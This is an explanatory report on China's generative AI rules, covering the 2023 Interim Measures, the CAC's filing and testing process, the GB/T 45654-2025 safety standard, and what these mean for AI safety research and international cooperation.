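# China's rules on generative AI and what they mean for safety research and international cooperation

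## Who makes AI rules in China, and what kinds of rule are there?

China regulates generative AI mainly through rules that government ministries issue, while technical standards and advisory documents fill in the detail. The central text is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August 2023 and were the first binding national rules in the world written specifically for generative AI. Many of their regulatory mechanisms came from two earlier Chinese rules, one on recommendation algorithms and one on synthetic media.

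Generative AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, is software that learns patterns from a very large number of examples and produces new text, images, audio, video or code. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and its developer cannot recall the copies. People who worry about the gravest dangers of AI usually distinguish misuse, in which people use AI to do harm (for example, to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon), from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. Chinese regulation began with much less extreme concerns about news feeds and face-swapping videos.

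### What each kind of document can compel

The terms "law", "provisions", "measures", "standard" and "framework" in the titles of Chinese AI documents mean different things, though an English reader can easily take them for near-synonyms. Two statutes of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, set out the differences. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) divides the power to make rules among state bodies and ranks the rules they make. The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines which punishments rules of each rank may create.

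| Instrument | Who makes it | Penalties it can create | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any, including detention | Cybersecurity Law |
| State Council regulation | The State Council, China's cabinet | Any except loss of personal freedom, and within the limits of any law on the subject | Network Data Regulations |
| Ministries' rule ("provisions", "measures") | One or more ministries or agencies | Details of penalties that higher texts already contain; where none exist, a warning, public criticism or a capped fine | Interim Measures |
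| National standard | Technical committees draft it | None of its own | Test requirements for AI models |
| Framework or guideline | Committees and agencies | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |

Most of the rules written for AI so far rank in the middle of this hierarchy. A ministry can act quickly because it needs no vote in the legislature, but Article 91 of the Legislation Law bars it from adding to anyone's obligations, or to its own powers, without a basis in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. This helps explain why Chinese AI rules begin by listing the laws they are based on. The 2022 rule on recommendation algorithms, translated into English by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) in *Translation*, cites the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law in its first article.

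The limit on penalties also keeps fines low. Under the algorithm rule, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, which is very little for a large internet platform. For several duties, including protecting gig workers and assessing security, the rule sets no fine and refers officials to any penalties in other laws and rules. Its enforcement therefore depends heavily on the statutes above it.

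State Council regulations are rarer in this field. One example is the Network Data Regulations, which require companies offering generative AI to strengthen the security of their training data, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China data protection and cybersecurity annual review of 2024*.

National standards rank below the ministries' rules. Companies must follow mandatory ones, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones. The difference is smaller in practice. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, treats non-mandatory standards on data and cybersecurity as a good reference point for companies trying to comply with binding law. An official who decides whether to accept a company's paperwork can also turn a recommended standard into something close to a requirement.

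### The agencies

The CAC leads AI rulemaking in China. It dates from 2014 and is both a Chinese Communist Party body and a government body. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, has reconstructed its role in AI policy in two papers. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) explains that the CAC's central mission has always been to control online content. Successive reorganisations have added cybersecurity and data policy. This history largely explains what the early AI rules focused on.

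Other ministries join in where their own fields are at stake:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology looks after the technology industry. It also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that evaluates AI models and lends the CAC technical expertise.
- The Ministry of Public Security runs the police, and co-signed both of the early rules.
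- The Ministry of Science and Technology deals with research. It did not sign either early rule, although an expert committee attached to it published ethical norms in 2021 under which humans should keep control of AI.

An agency that co-signs a rule can influence its text. After the State Administration for Market Regulation, the antitrust authority, signed on to the algorithm rule between the draft and the final version, the rule gained an article against using algorithms for monopolistic ends. Sheehan thinks the agency most likely asked for it.

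The standards, which set out what compliance means in technical terms, come from TC260, the national technical committee on cybersecurity. It works under the CAC, the Standardization Administration and the industry ministry, according to the Seconded European Standardization Expert in China, or SESEC (2024), which follows Chinese standards work for Europe. The programme of TC260's March 2026 meeting, published by SESEC (2026), lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as the committee's chairman. This gives the CAC, which also leads on the rules, more control over the committee than shared oversight alone would.

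### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English translators usually have to choose between them. In a 2018 speech, Xi Jinping, China's leader, called on the country to ensure that AI is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. If the word is translated as "safe", Xi was asking for AI that does not injure people or behave in ways its makers never intended, a goal that a safety researcher in London or San Francisco could support. If it is translated as "secure", he was asking for AI that enemies cannot penetrate and that does not endanger the state. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) uses "safe [or secure]", which is probably more faithful to the original, since a Chinese listener does not need to pick one meaning.

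A notice by the compliance service DataGuidance, *China* (2024), uses "AI safety governance framework" in its headline and "Artificial Intelligence Security Governance Framework" in its opening sentence for the same document. The frequency of "AI safety" in translated Chinese policy is therefore weak evidence of concern with catastrophic risk. To judge that concern, a reader has to check which hazards the passage lists.

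### The two rules that came first

The rule on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. It covers algorithms that decide what people see in news feeds and search results, as well as software that dispatches couriers or generates content. Its core requirements are political. Companies must uphold "mainstream value orientations" and have staff intervene in what the front page and trending lists display. The rule also gives users the right to turn recommendations off and to get an explanation when an algorithm greatly affects their interests. It prohibits unreasonable price discrimination and requires platforms to protect the pay and rest of workers whose jobs an algorithm assigns.

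The deep synthesis rule took effect next, on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" is China's official term for using deep learning and similar techniques to make or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). Under the provisions, providers (the organisations and people who offer a service) must verify users' real identities before letting them publish, and must review both what users type in and what the service produces. App stores must check that a service has completed the required paperwork.

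Three tools from these two rules recur in everything that came later. One is the filing (*bei'an*), a registration with the CAC. It applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation", roughly those that could sway what many people think or get them to act together. Under the 2022 text, a company files within ten working days after launch, and the regulator must issue a number within thirty working days if the documents are complete. On its face, the filing notifies the regulator but gives it no veto, though from 2023 officials began to treat it more like a licence.

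The public part of a filing contains little information. A user manual on the registry's website, which Sheehan examined, shows that the CAC privately collects much more, including the datasets behind an algorithm and whether the input data contain biometric or personal information. Officials may not have been able to use all this at first. Sheehan cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, resorted to metaphors because the CAC's officials understood so little of the technical detail. Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app, one for each algorithm in it.

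The second regulatory tool is the security assessment, in which the provider examines a system's risks itself or pays a professional body to do so. The deep synthesis rule requires an assessment for tools that edit faces or voices, and for tools whose output might involve national security or the nation's image. The third regulatory tool is labelling. Providers must mark synthetic content in a way that does not interfere with its use, and add a conspicuous label where the content could mislead the public. The rule forbids removing the marks.

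### How a rule gets made

Sheehan traces many provisions of China's AI rules to scholars and think tanks, and argues that the rules mostly do not come from Xi himself, although many outsiders assume they do. Xi sets the direction of policy and nobody will contradict his stated wishes, but state media have not credited him with directing the AI rules. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers: a change in the world creates a problem; party ideology defines what kind of problem it is; scholars, journalists, companies and think tanks debate remedies; and ministries write some of those remedies into rules. Ideas move back and forth between the layers, and the order varies.

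The algorithm rule began with Toutiao, ByteDance's news app, which by 2016 was the most popular in China. That December its founder told a business magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief. Within days the *People's Daily*, the party's flagship newspaper, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief more than ever. Until then the party had always been able to hold a person responsible for choosing a news story, but Toutiao had given that choice to software. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and in 2019 it assigned a committee led by CAICT to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

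The clause on gig workers came instead from a magazine investigation. In September 2020 *Renwu* published a long report, based on the work of Chinese sociologists, on delivery riders who ran red lights to meet an algorithm's deadlines. It caused a public outcry, and within a year the CAC's draft contained a clause protecting such workers. This is the best-supported link in Sheehan's account, because advisers who worked on the rule told him that the investigation led to the clause.

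Corporate influence is harder to trace. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, the company that owns WeChat, published a report arguing that "deepfake" stigmatised a useful technology and proposing "deep synthesis" instead. State media had never used the term before. The CAC's draft of January 2022 adopted it and defined it to cover far more than face-swapping. Sheehan could not establish how the term got into the draft. The report may have led regulators to adopt both the milder term and the broader scope, but he allows that they may have planned a broad rule anyway.

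The CAC drafts its rules largely in private. One of its bureaus leads the work and consults outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one rule, and may ask a few to write passages. The draft goes to the CAC's other bureaus, then to other ministries, then to the public for comment. It then goes back to the ministries before the final version appears, and several of them often co-sign it.

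The 2023 rules on generative AI went through the same stages much faster. The process began with ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, five days after Chinese regulators signed the deep synthesis rule. On paper that rule already covered ChatGPT, since its definition of deep synthesis includes "question-and-answer dialogues", but its drafters had been thinking about deepfakes. Labels that help people watching a forged video do much less about a chatbot that writes fluently on any subject, including politics. The rule also applied only to services delivered over the internet, so it did not cover offline software.

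On 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI. A different part of the CAC seems to have written them, the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau instead of the Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law, though Sheehan infers this sort of thing partly from which office receives the public's comments. Providers would have had to ensure that their training data and their models' output were "true and accurate", which no language model of the time could manage. Two of the party's ideological aims now conflicted, controlling information and leading the world in AI by 2030, a goal the State Council had set in 2017. Chinese scholars, companies and officials were soon arguing over how to keep control of content without crushing an industry that had barely started.

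## What do the 2023 Interim Measures require?

The CAC closed public comment on the draft Interim Measures on 10 May 2023 and approved a revised text on 23 May. Six other agencies agreed to the revision, which has 24 articles and is noticeably milder than the draft. The Interim Measures are still in force. Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of current AI rules by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, includes them. The CAC published details of 72 newly filed services in May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026).

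Almost all the duties fall on providers. Under Article 22, providers include anyone who offers a service through a programming interface, which lets other companies' software use the model.

### Who has to comply

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The Measures do not cover technology that a Chinese company develops for use in other countries (Fortune, 2023). Where the state has separate rules for AI in news, publishing, film or the arts, those rules apply.

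The same article contains the research exemption, which covers companies, industry associations, universities, research institutes, public cultural bodies and similar organisations that research, develop or use generative AI. They qualify only if they "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public", as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Nobody has to apply for the exemption, and it covers both commercial and academic work, whatever the model's size or abilities.

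The exemption applies only to the Interim Measures, so laboratories must still follow the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. It also stops protecting a model once the developer releases it to the public. Article 7 governs how providers train their models, and Article 19 lets inspectors ask about training data, so a company that releases a model may have to account for choices it made while exempt. Anyone who hopes to release a model therefore has good reason to keep records from the start.

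### Content, training data and responsibility

Article 4 sets the rules on content. Services must uphold the "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official list of virtues, which includes patriotism and harmony. They must not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or split the country, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. The article also bans violence, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

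The article also protects individuals and competitors. Providers must take effective measures against discrimination when they design algorithms, choose training data, build models and run services. They must respect people's privacy, reputation and image, and must not endanger anyone's physical or mental health. They may not use an advantage in algorithms, data or platforms to build a monopoly. They must also take effective measures to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate and reliable.

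Some of these duties are stricter than others. A provider that takes effective measures to improve accuracy has complied with the accuracy clause even if its chatbot gets a date wrong. But the service must not generate banned political content, whatever measures the provider takes. Article 4 also applies to people who use a service, but the penalties in Article 21 apply only to providers.

Article 7 deals with training data. Providers must use data and foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt for particular products) from lawful sources. They must not infringe intellectual property, and they need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the data's quality, including its truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity. The article does not explain what makes the source of a foundation model lawful,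 which matters to any company that builds on someone else's model.

Article 8 covers annotation, which means labelling the examples a model learns from. Providers must write clear and workable rules for annotators, train them, assess the quality of their work and check samples of it.

Under Article 9, a provider bears responsibility as a "producer of online information content". The legal scholars Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, trace this term to a 2019 CAC rule that separates those who create content from the platforms that carry it and the people who use them. If a user gets a chatbot to write a banned slogan, the provider counts as the producer, even though none of its employees saw the slogan. Sun and Zeng note that the category fits awkwardly because providers are less directly connected to the content than ordinary authors are.

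Article 9 also requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users. Cai and Zhu (2023), in *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on the Generative Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that providers could use these agreements to transfer compliance risks to users. Sun and Zeng doubt that providers could transfer all of the risk, and the text of the Measures supports their view. An agreement might let a provider recover some of its losses from a user, but the regulator can still hold the provider responsible.

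### Users' data, labels and illegal content

Under Article 10, providers must publish their service's intended users and uses, and take effective measures to keep minors from becoming dependent on it. Article 11 requires providers to protect what users type and the records of their use. Providers must not collect unnecessary personal information, or illegally keep or share records that identify a user. People can ask to see, copy, correct or delete their personal information.

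Article 12 requires providers to label images, video and other output as the deep synthesis rule prescribes. Since September 2025, a separate labelling rule has specified that providers must put both a visible or audible label on the content and a hidden one in the file's metadata, as Xie and colleagues explain.

A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through retraining or other measures, and report to the authorities (Article 14). If it discovers that a user is doing something illegal with the service, it must warn the user or restrict, suspend or terminate their access. It must also keep records and report the user's conduct. Article 15 requires providers to run an accessible complaints system with published procedures and response times, and Article 18 lets users complain directly to the authorities.

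### Filing, inspection and penalties

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing only for public-facing services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilisation", the same test as in the algorithm rule. It leaves the contents of the assessment to other documents and does not expressly require providers to wait for approval before launch. Sheehan found that, in practice, officials did not accept a filing until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security.

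Under Article 19, inspectors can require the provider of any service that the Measures cover to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support. An inspector could well demand data as a form of support, but the wording is vaguer than Sun and Zeng's conclusion that providers must hand over the actual data and algorithms. The article does not mention the model's trained parameters or a right to run tests on the model. Inspectors must keep the trade secrets and personal information they see confidential.

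Article 20 requires the CAC to have the relevant bodies take technical and other measures against services from abroad that break Chinese rules, which in practice means blocking access. Many foreign companies already refused Chinese customers, but people got around the restrictions, and sellers on the shopping site Taobao were offering ChatGPT logins shortly after its release. According to Cai and Zhu, a Chinese company that builds a foreign service into its own product must also comply with the rules.

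At least one app store acted before Article 20 took effect. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that a leading app store announced on 31 July 2023 that it was taking down nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services. The store told developers that their apps lacked the necessary licences and referred them to the deep synthesis rule.

Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties in China's laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress, and in other laws and regulations. If none of these provides a penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to do so or the case is serious. Conduct that amounts to a crime can be prosecuted.

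### One model in three settings

None of the duties in the Interim Measures apply to a company that trains a language model only its own engineers can use, even if the model explains how to make explosives or produces banned political content, but other rules do. Ten government departments issued a trial rule on ethics review in 2026 that covers universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that work on AI, so the company may need an ethics review before it has any outside users. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) lists controllability among the things reviewers should examine.

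The company then sells the model to an insurer, whose staff use it to summarise claims. Article 2 exempts the insurer because it only uses generative AI internally. The seller is probably exempt too, but this is less certain because selling access through a programming interface can make a company a provider. Sun and Zeng cite an expert opinion, published on the CAC's WeChat account, that supports exempting this kind of supply between organisations, though the opinion does not bind inspectors. The deep synthesis rule has no exemption for business customers, so some of its duties, such as labelling, may still apply to an online service.

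If an insurer puts a Hangzhou company's model on its website to answer customers' questions, the insurer is serving the public and becomes a provider. The Hangzhou company may be one too if it supplies the model through an API. The Measures do not divide a provider's duties between the two companies. This makes Article 7's rules on training data awkward to apply, because the insurer may know little about the data.

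When the company opens its own chatbot to the public, all of the duties apply. It must follow the rules on content, data, annotation and labelling, take responsibility as the producer, protect users' data, act on illegal content, handle complaints and cooperate with inspections. A general chatbot that will discuss the news almost certainly needs an assessment and a filing as well, though a tool that only removes background noise from recordings might not.

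The duties have changed at each step because different people could use the same model. It is less clear how the Measures would apply if the company published an open-weight model without running a service. Sun and Zeng raised this question about the draft in June 2023, and the final text does not mention open-source or open-weight models.

### From the April draft to the final text

The table compares the draft measures with the final version. For the draft, it uses the English and Chinese versions in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). For the final version, it uses the official Chinese text, the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023).

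| Matter | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing agencies | CAC alone | CAC and six others |
| Research and internal use | No express exemption (Art. 2) | Exempt if the public has no access (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Content must be "true and accurate" (Art. 4) | Effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Grounds of discrimination | Include race (Art. 4) | Race removed, health added (Art. 4) |
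| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to guarantee it (Art. 7) | Effective measures to improve it (Art. 7) |
| Assessment and filing | All public services, before launch (Art. 6) | Services that could sway opinion or mobilise people (Art. 17) |
| Identity checks | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | No such clause |
| Dependence on the service | Protection for all users (Art. 10) | Protection for minors (Art. 10) |
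| Profiling of users | Banned (Art. 11) | No ban (Art. 11) |
| Banned output | Retraining or similar measures within three months to prevent a repeat (Art. 15) | Prompt removal, correction and a report to the authorities; no three-month deadline (Art. 14) |
| Misuse by users | Suspension or termination for illegal or unethical conduct, including spam and malicious software (Art. 19) | Graduated action against illegal conduct, with records and a report (Art. 14) |
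| Foreign services | No specific clause | Technical measures against those that break the rules (Art. 20) |
| Fixed fine | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | None (Art. 21) |

Some of these deletions changed less than they seem to. The deep synthesis rule still required providers to verify users' real identities, so dropping the identity clause did not let people use chatbots anonymously. Removing the fixed fine did not change the fines set by statute. Providers must still correct a model that produces illegal content, and Article 14 lists retraining as one way to do it.

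The draft may never have covered pure research, in which case the July exemption only made an existing limit explicit. DigiChina's translation applies the draft to "the research, development, and use of products with generative AI functions" and, separately, to public services. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call this translation misleading. They read the Chinese sentence as covering people who develop or use such products *and* offer services to the public. The grammar favours their reading, because no word in the Chinese marks public services as a separate case. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) describes "to the public" as an addition to the final text, but the Chinese draft already contained the phrase.

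Developers still had reason to want the exemption in writing. Three other Han Kun lawyers, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), say in *平衡与发展* that it incorporated public comments and greatly reduced the compliance burden while a model is under development. It also reassured companies that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices.

Several groups pushed for the other changes. Industry representatives and lawyers objected that nobody could guarantee the truth of training data from the open internet or other AI systems. Seven Chinese scholars proposed limiting security assessments to services that could actually influence public opinion, which is close to what Article 17 now does. The three-month deadline would have meant retraining outside a developer's normal schedule, and The China Project thought this would be especially hard on open-source developers, who might have to keep fixing old models.

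Sun and Zeng name six technology companies, including Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime, among those whose feedback seems to have influenced the text. They also name research institutes attached to government bodies such as the industry ministry. Their evidence is mainly that later revisions matched public criticism, so they cannot tell which critic prompted which change.

The new signatories probably mattered too. They included the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The China Project saw the science ministry as a counterweight to the CAC and its focus on security and information control. The final text also added the law on scientific and technological progress as a legal basis, along with several articles meant to encourage innovation. One of them, Article 6, promotes shared computing power and public training data.

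### International cooperation and the missing dangers

Article 6 also encourages international exchange and cooperation "in an equal and mutually beneficial way", in the same sentence that encourages independent innovation in algorithms, chips and software. It also encourages participation in making international rules on generative AI. The April draft already supported international cooperation on basic technologies, but the wording on international rules is new. Article 6 creates no programme or budget and does not mention safety as a subject for cooperation. Its modest practical value is that a Chinese institute that wants to work with foreigners can cite a national rule in support.

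None of the 24 articles mentions loss of control or any specific dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. The Measures set no threshold of computing power or ability above which a developer takes on extra duties. Article 3 provides for regulating services by category and grade, but Article 16 leaves the categories to later rules. Article 13 uses the word *anquan* ("safe") in a narrow sense, to describe a "safe, stable and sustained" service that users can rely on.

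Some misuse would be illegal under the Measures. A chatbot that produced propaganda for a terrorist group would break Article 4, and a provider that found a customer using its model to commit fraud would have to act under Article 14. But Article 14 applies only once the provider has discovered the problem, and no article requires a developer to check beforehand whether a model could help someone cause mass casualties. The draft listed writing malicious software as a reason to cut off a user. The final text replaced the draft's examples with the general phrase "illegal activities", which would cover most of the same cases without naming them.

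The official explanation of the Measures does not mention catastrophe either. The question-and-answer text *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问* quotes Xi telling the Politburo to value the development of general-purpose AI and take risk prevention seriously. It then lists the problems generative AI has caused: false information, violations of personal information rights, threats to data security, and bias and discrimination.

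## What must a company show before it launches a model?

Before a company opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, it has to test the model, write up the results and give officials access so they can test it too. Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only a security assessment and a filing. The CAC worked out the other steps in practice, and TC260 wrote technical requirements that went through several versions between 2023 and 2025.

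### One application, from form to number

A Chinese company that has trained its own chatbot for public use normally begins with the algorithm filing, which dates from the 2022 rule and is mostly a formality. Serving the public then requires a much harder filing, usually called the large-model filing. Bit Wise reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that Chinese lawyers call this a "dual registration system". In the spring of 2024, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, interviewed several lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

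The Guangzhou city government's guide to filing, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the steps. The company reports to the CAC's provincial office and receives a form. It gathers its documents, runs its own assessment, sets up test accounts and submits everything to the provincial office, where officials review the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, they tell the company what to change and it submits again. When the application passes, they send it to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and does a technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails at the national stage has to start the filing again.

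The company submits a package that includes the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotators, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. It also supplies two kinds of test account, one with its added content filters on and one with them off. With the filters off, officials can see what the model produces by itself.

Nobody has published the questions that officials ask. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that the CAC had made ByteDance, Alibaba and the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI take part in a review, according to the excerpt in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Many of the questions concerned politically sensitive topics and Xi Jinping, and officials also looked at training data and safety procedures, according to The Decoder's account of the same report. Some of Bit Wise's lawyers said that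 the CAC hires outside agencies to do the testing, but could not say which. They also disagreed about whether provincial offices test models or only forward the paperwork. Guangdong's office tests them, according to the Guangzhou guide, but other provinces may work differently.

The guide sets no deadline for either office. Tech Jacks Solutions' *CAC Filing System* (2026), a consultancy's web guide, estimates three to six months for a full filing. That estimate is compatible with a 2024 account from an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou, who said testing had taken months of trial and error.

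A company whose product only calls somebody else's filed model through a programming interface completes a simpler "registration" (*dengji*) instead of a filing. It receives a launch number and does not have to submit a security assessment report. An insurer that puts a filed chatbot on its website would take this route. According to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a commercial adviser's explainer, a company that fine-tunes a model or runs its own copy still needs a full filing. A company that downloads and runs an open-weight model therefore saves the cost of training one but must still complete a full filing with the CAC.

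Accounts differ on who decides a registration. AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration* describes registration as mainly a matter for the provincial office, but according to the Guangzhou guide, both registrations and filings go to the national CAC.

### Why the filing works as an approval

In practice, a company must now file before it launches a public chatbot. Officials test the model and withhold the filing number until they are satisfied. The written rules allow a company to launch first and file afterwards, as under the 2022 algorithm rule.

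Sheehan compared the process to licensing, but the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, cited lawyers who said that many firms only had to register their assessments with the CAC's local offices. Both could be right about different filings, since the algorithm filing requires little. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's comparison for the large-model filing.

The CAC never has to formally refuse a company. One lawyer said it is not really possible to fail, because the company adjusts its model and tries again, though some companies may repeat this for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate. Launching without a number would be conspicuous, because products already on the market must display their model's name and its filing or launch number, as China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace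 Administration of China* (2025) reports.

This gives Chinese officials a chance that many governments lack to examine a model and stop its public release. In principle, they could also check for dangers other than banned content. According to one of the lawyers, though, the CAC was already struggling with the number of applications in 2024 and was thinking of reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, promised that August to streamline the filing process and reduce companies' costs.

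### The tests in the national standard

A company preparing its assessment works from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the state issued in April 2025 and which took effect that November. The standard is based on TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), numbered TC260-003, which was first released as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek among the national standard's drafting organisations, so some of the companies assessed against the standard helped to write it.

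The standard is only "recommended", but according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, it is a requirement in practice because providers must submit their keyword lists and test questions when they file.

Almost everything in the standard refers to a list of 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern content that violates the core socialist values, and largely repeat the bans in Article 4 of the Interim Measures, such as the one on separatism.
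- Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including their health, reputation and privacy.
- Two apply to sensitive uses such as medical information, where an answer can be grossly inaccurate or simply useless.

The table gives the figures from the final standard. "Clean" means free of the listed risks.

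| What the company checks | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample of unspecified size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | At least 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
| Keyword list | 10,000 entries, updated weekly | None |
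| Model's answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% clean |
| Model's answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% clean |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | No more than 5% refused |

Only the 5% limit on data sources and the 90% threshold for answers appear in the main text. The other figures are in an appendix marked "for reference".

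The company must check each data source before collecting from it. If 6% of a sample from a web forum is illegal or unhealthy, the company may not use the forum at all. It screens the data it does collect with keyword filters, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) or human spot checks. The company must also be able to show where the data came from, with a licence for open datasets, a contract for purchased ones, collection records for data it gathered itself, and users' authorisation for what they typed. It needs several sources for each language, and must combine foreign data with Chinese data in "reasonable" proportions.

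An assessor checks a sample of at least 4,000 items for personal information, and a single item that contains it without consent or another legal basis is enough to fail the check. Taken literally, this requirement is close to impossible to meet for a dataset scraped from much of the internet. Bit Wise reports in *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* that several lawyers said the rules on tracing data and respecting intellectual property are difficult to enforce. It also cites an anonymous technology worker who said companies could use non-compliant data and conceal it. In April 2024, Alibaba publicly asked for looser control of what goes into a model in return for more control of what comes out.

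The keyword list and test questions focus on politics and discrimination. The list must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and illegal-content risks and at least 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination, but it needs none for the commercial and personal-rights groups. The bank of 2,000 test questions must include at least 50 for each of those first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The questions must cover every language and every kind of output the service offers.

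The last row of the table is meant to stop companies from passing most content tests by training their models to refuse anything about China. The questions that a model must not refuse cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. A model that refuses all questions about Chinese history will fail, and so will one that answers everything. A company with a specialised model, such as one for engineering, can leave out subjects outside the model's field, but must then show that the model refuses questions on them.

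The company writes its own questions, draws the sample and judges the answers. It may hire an outside assessor, but hardly any companies had done so by 2024, according to people in the industry. Officials seem to compensate for this self-assessment by asking for more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, said provincial offices often demand higher scores. It advised clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to show a refusal rate of at least 97%.

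### What changed between versions

The percentages in the table have not moved since the first draft. Most of the changes concern what surrounds them.

| Matter | Draft, October 2023 | TC260-003, February 2024 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source over the 5% limit | Goes on a blacklist | Company may not collect from it or train on it | As in 2024 |
| Hand check of training data | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items in total | 4,000 items of each type |
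| Errors in answers | None allowed | Measures to reduce them | As in 2024 |
| Another developer's model | No development on an unfiled model | Services must use a filed model | No clause |
| Deception, self-replication, weapons | No clause | Providers should be cautious | No clause |
| Users who keep entering banned content | No clause | Suspension after three times in a row or five in a day | Provider sets the number |
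| Major update to the model | New assessment and new filing | New in-house assessment | As in 2024 |
| In-house assessment report | Three responsible people sign | Three responsible people sign | No clause |
| Models that run on a user's device | No clause | No clause | Keyword filter, logs and updates |

Some readers took the clause on other developers' models as a ban on foreign models such as Meta's Llama, while some lawyers thought a company could still get approval if it fine-tuned a foreign model enough. The final standard omits the clause and leaves the question to the officials who handle the filing.

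The 2024 document also told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to its possible use in writing malicious software or making biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks. The draft national standard omitted the passage three months later, and AI Safety in China notes that the final standard omits it too.

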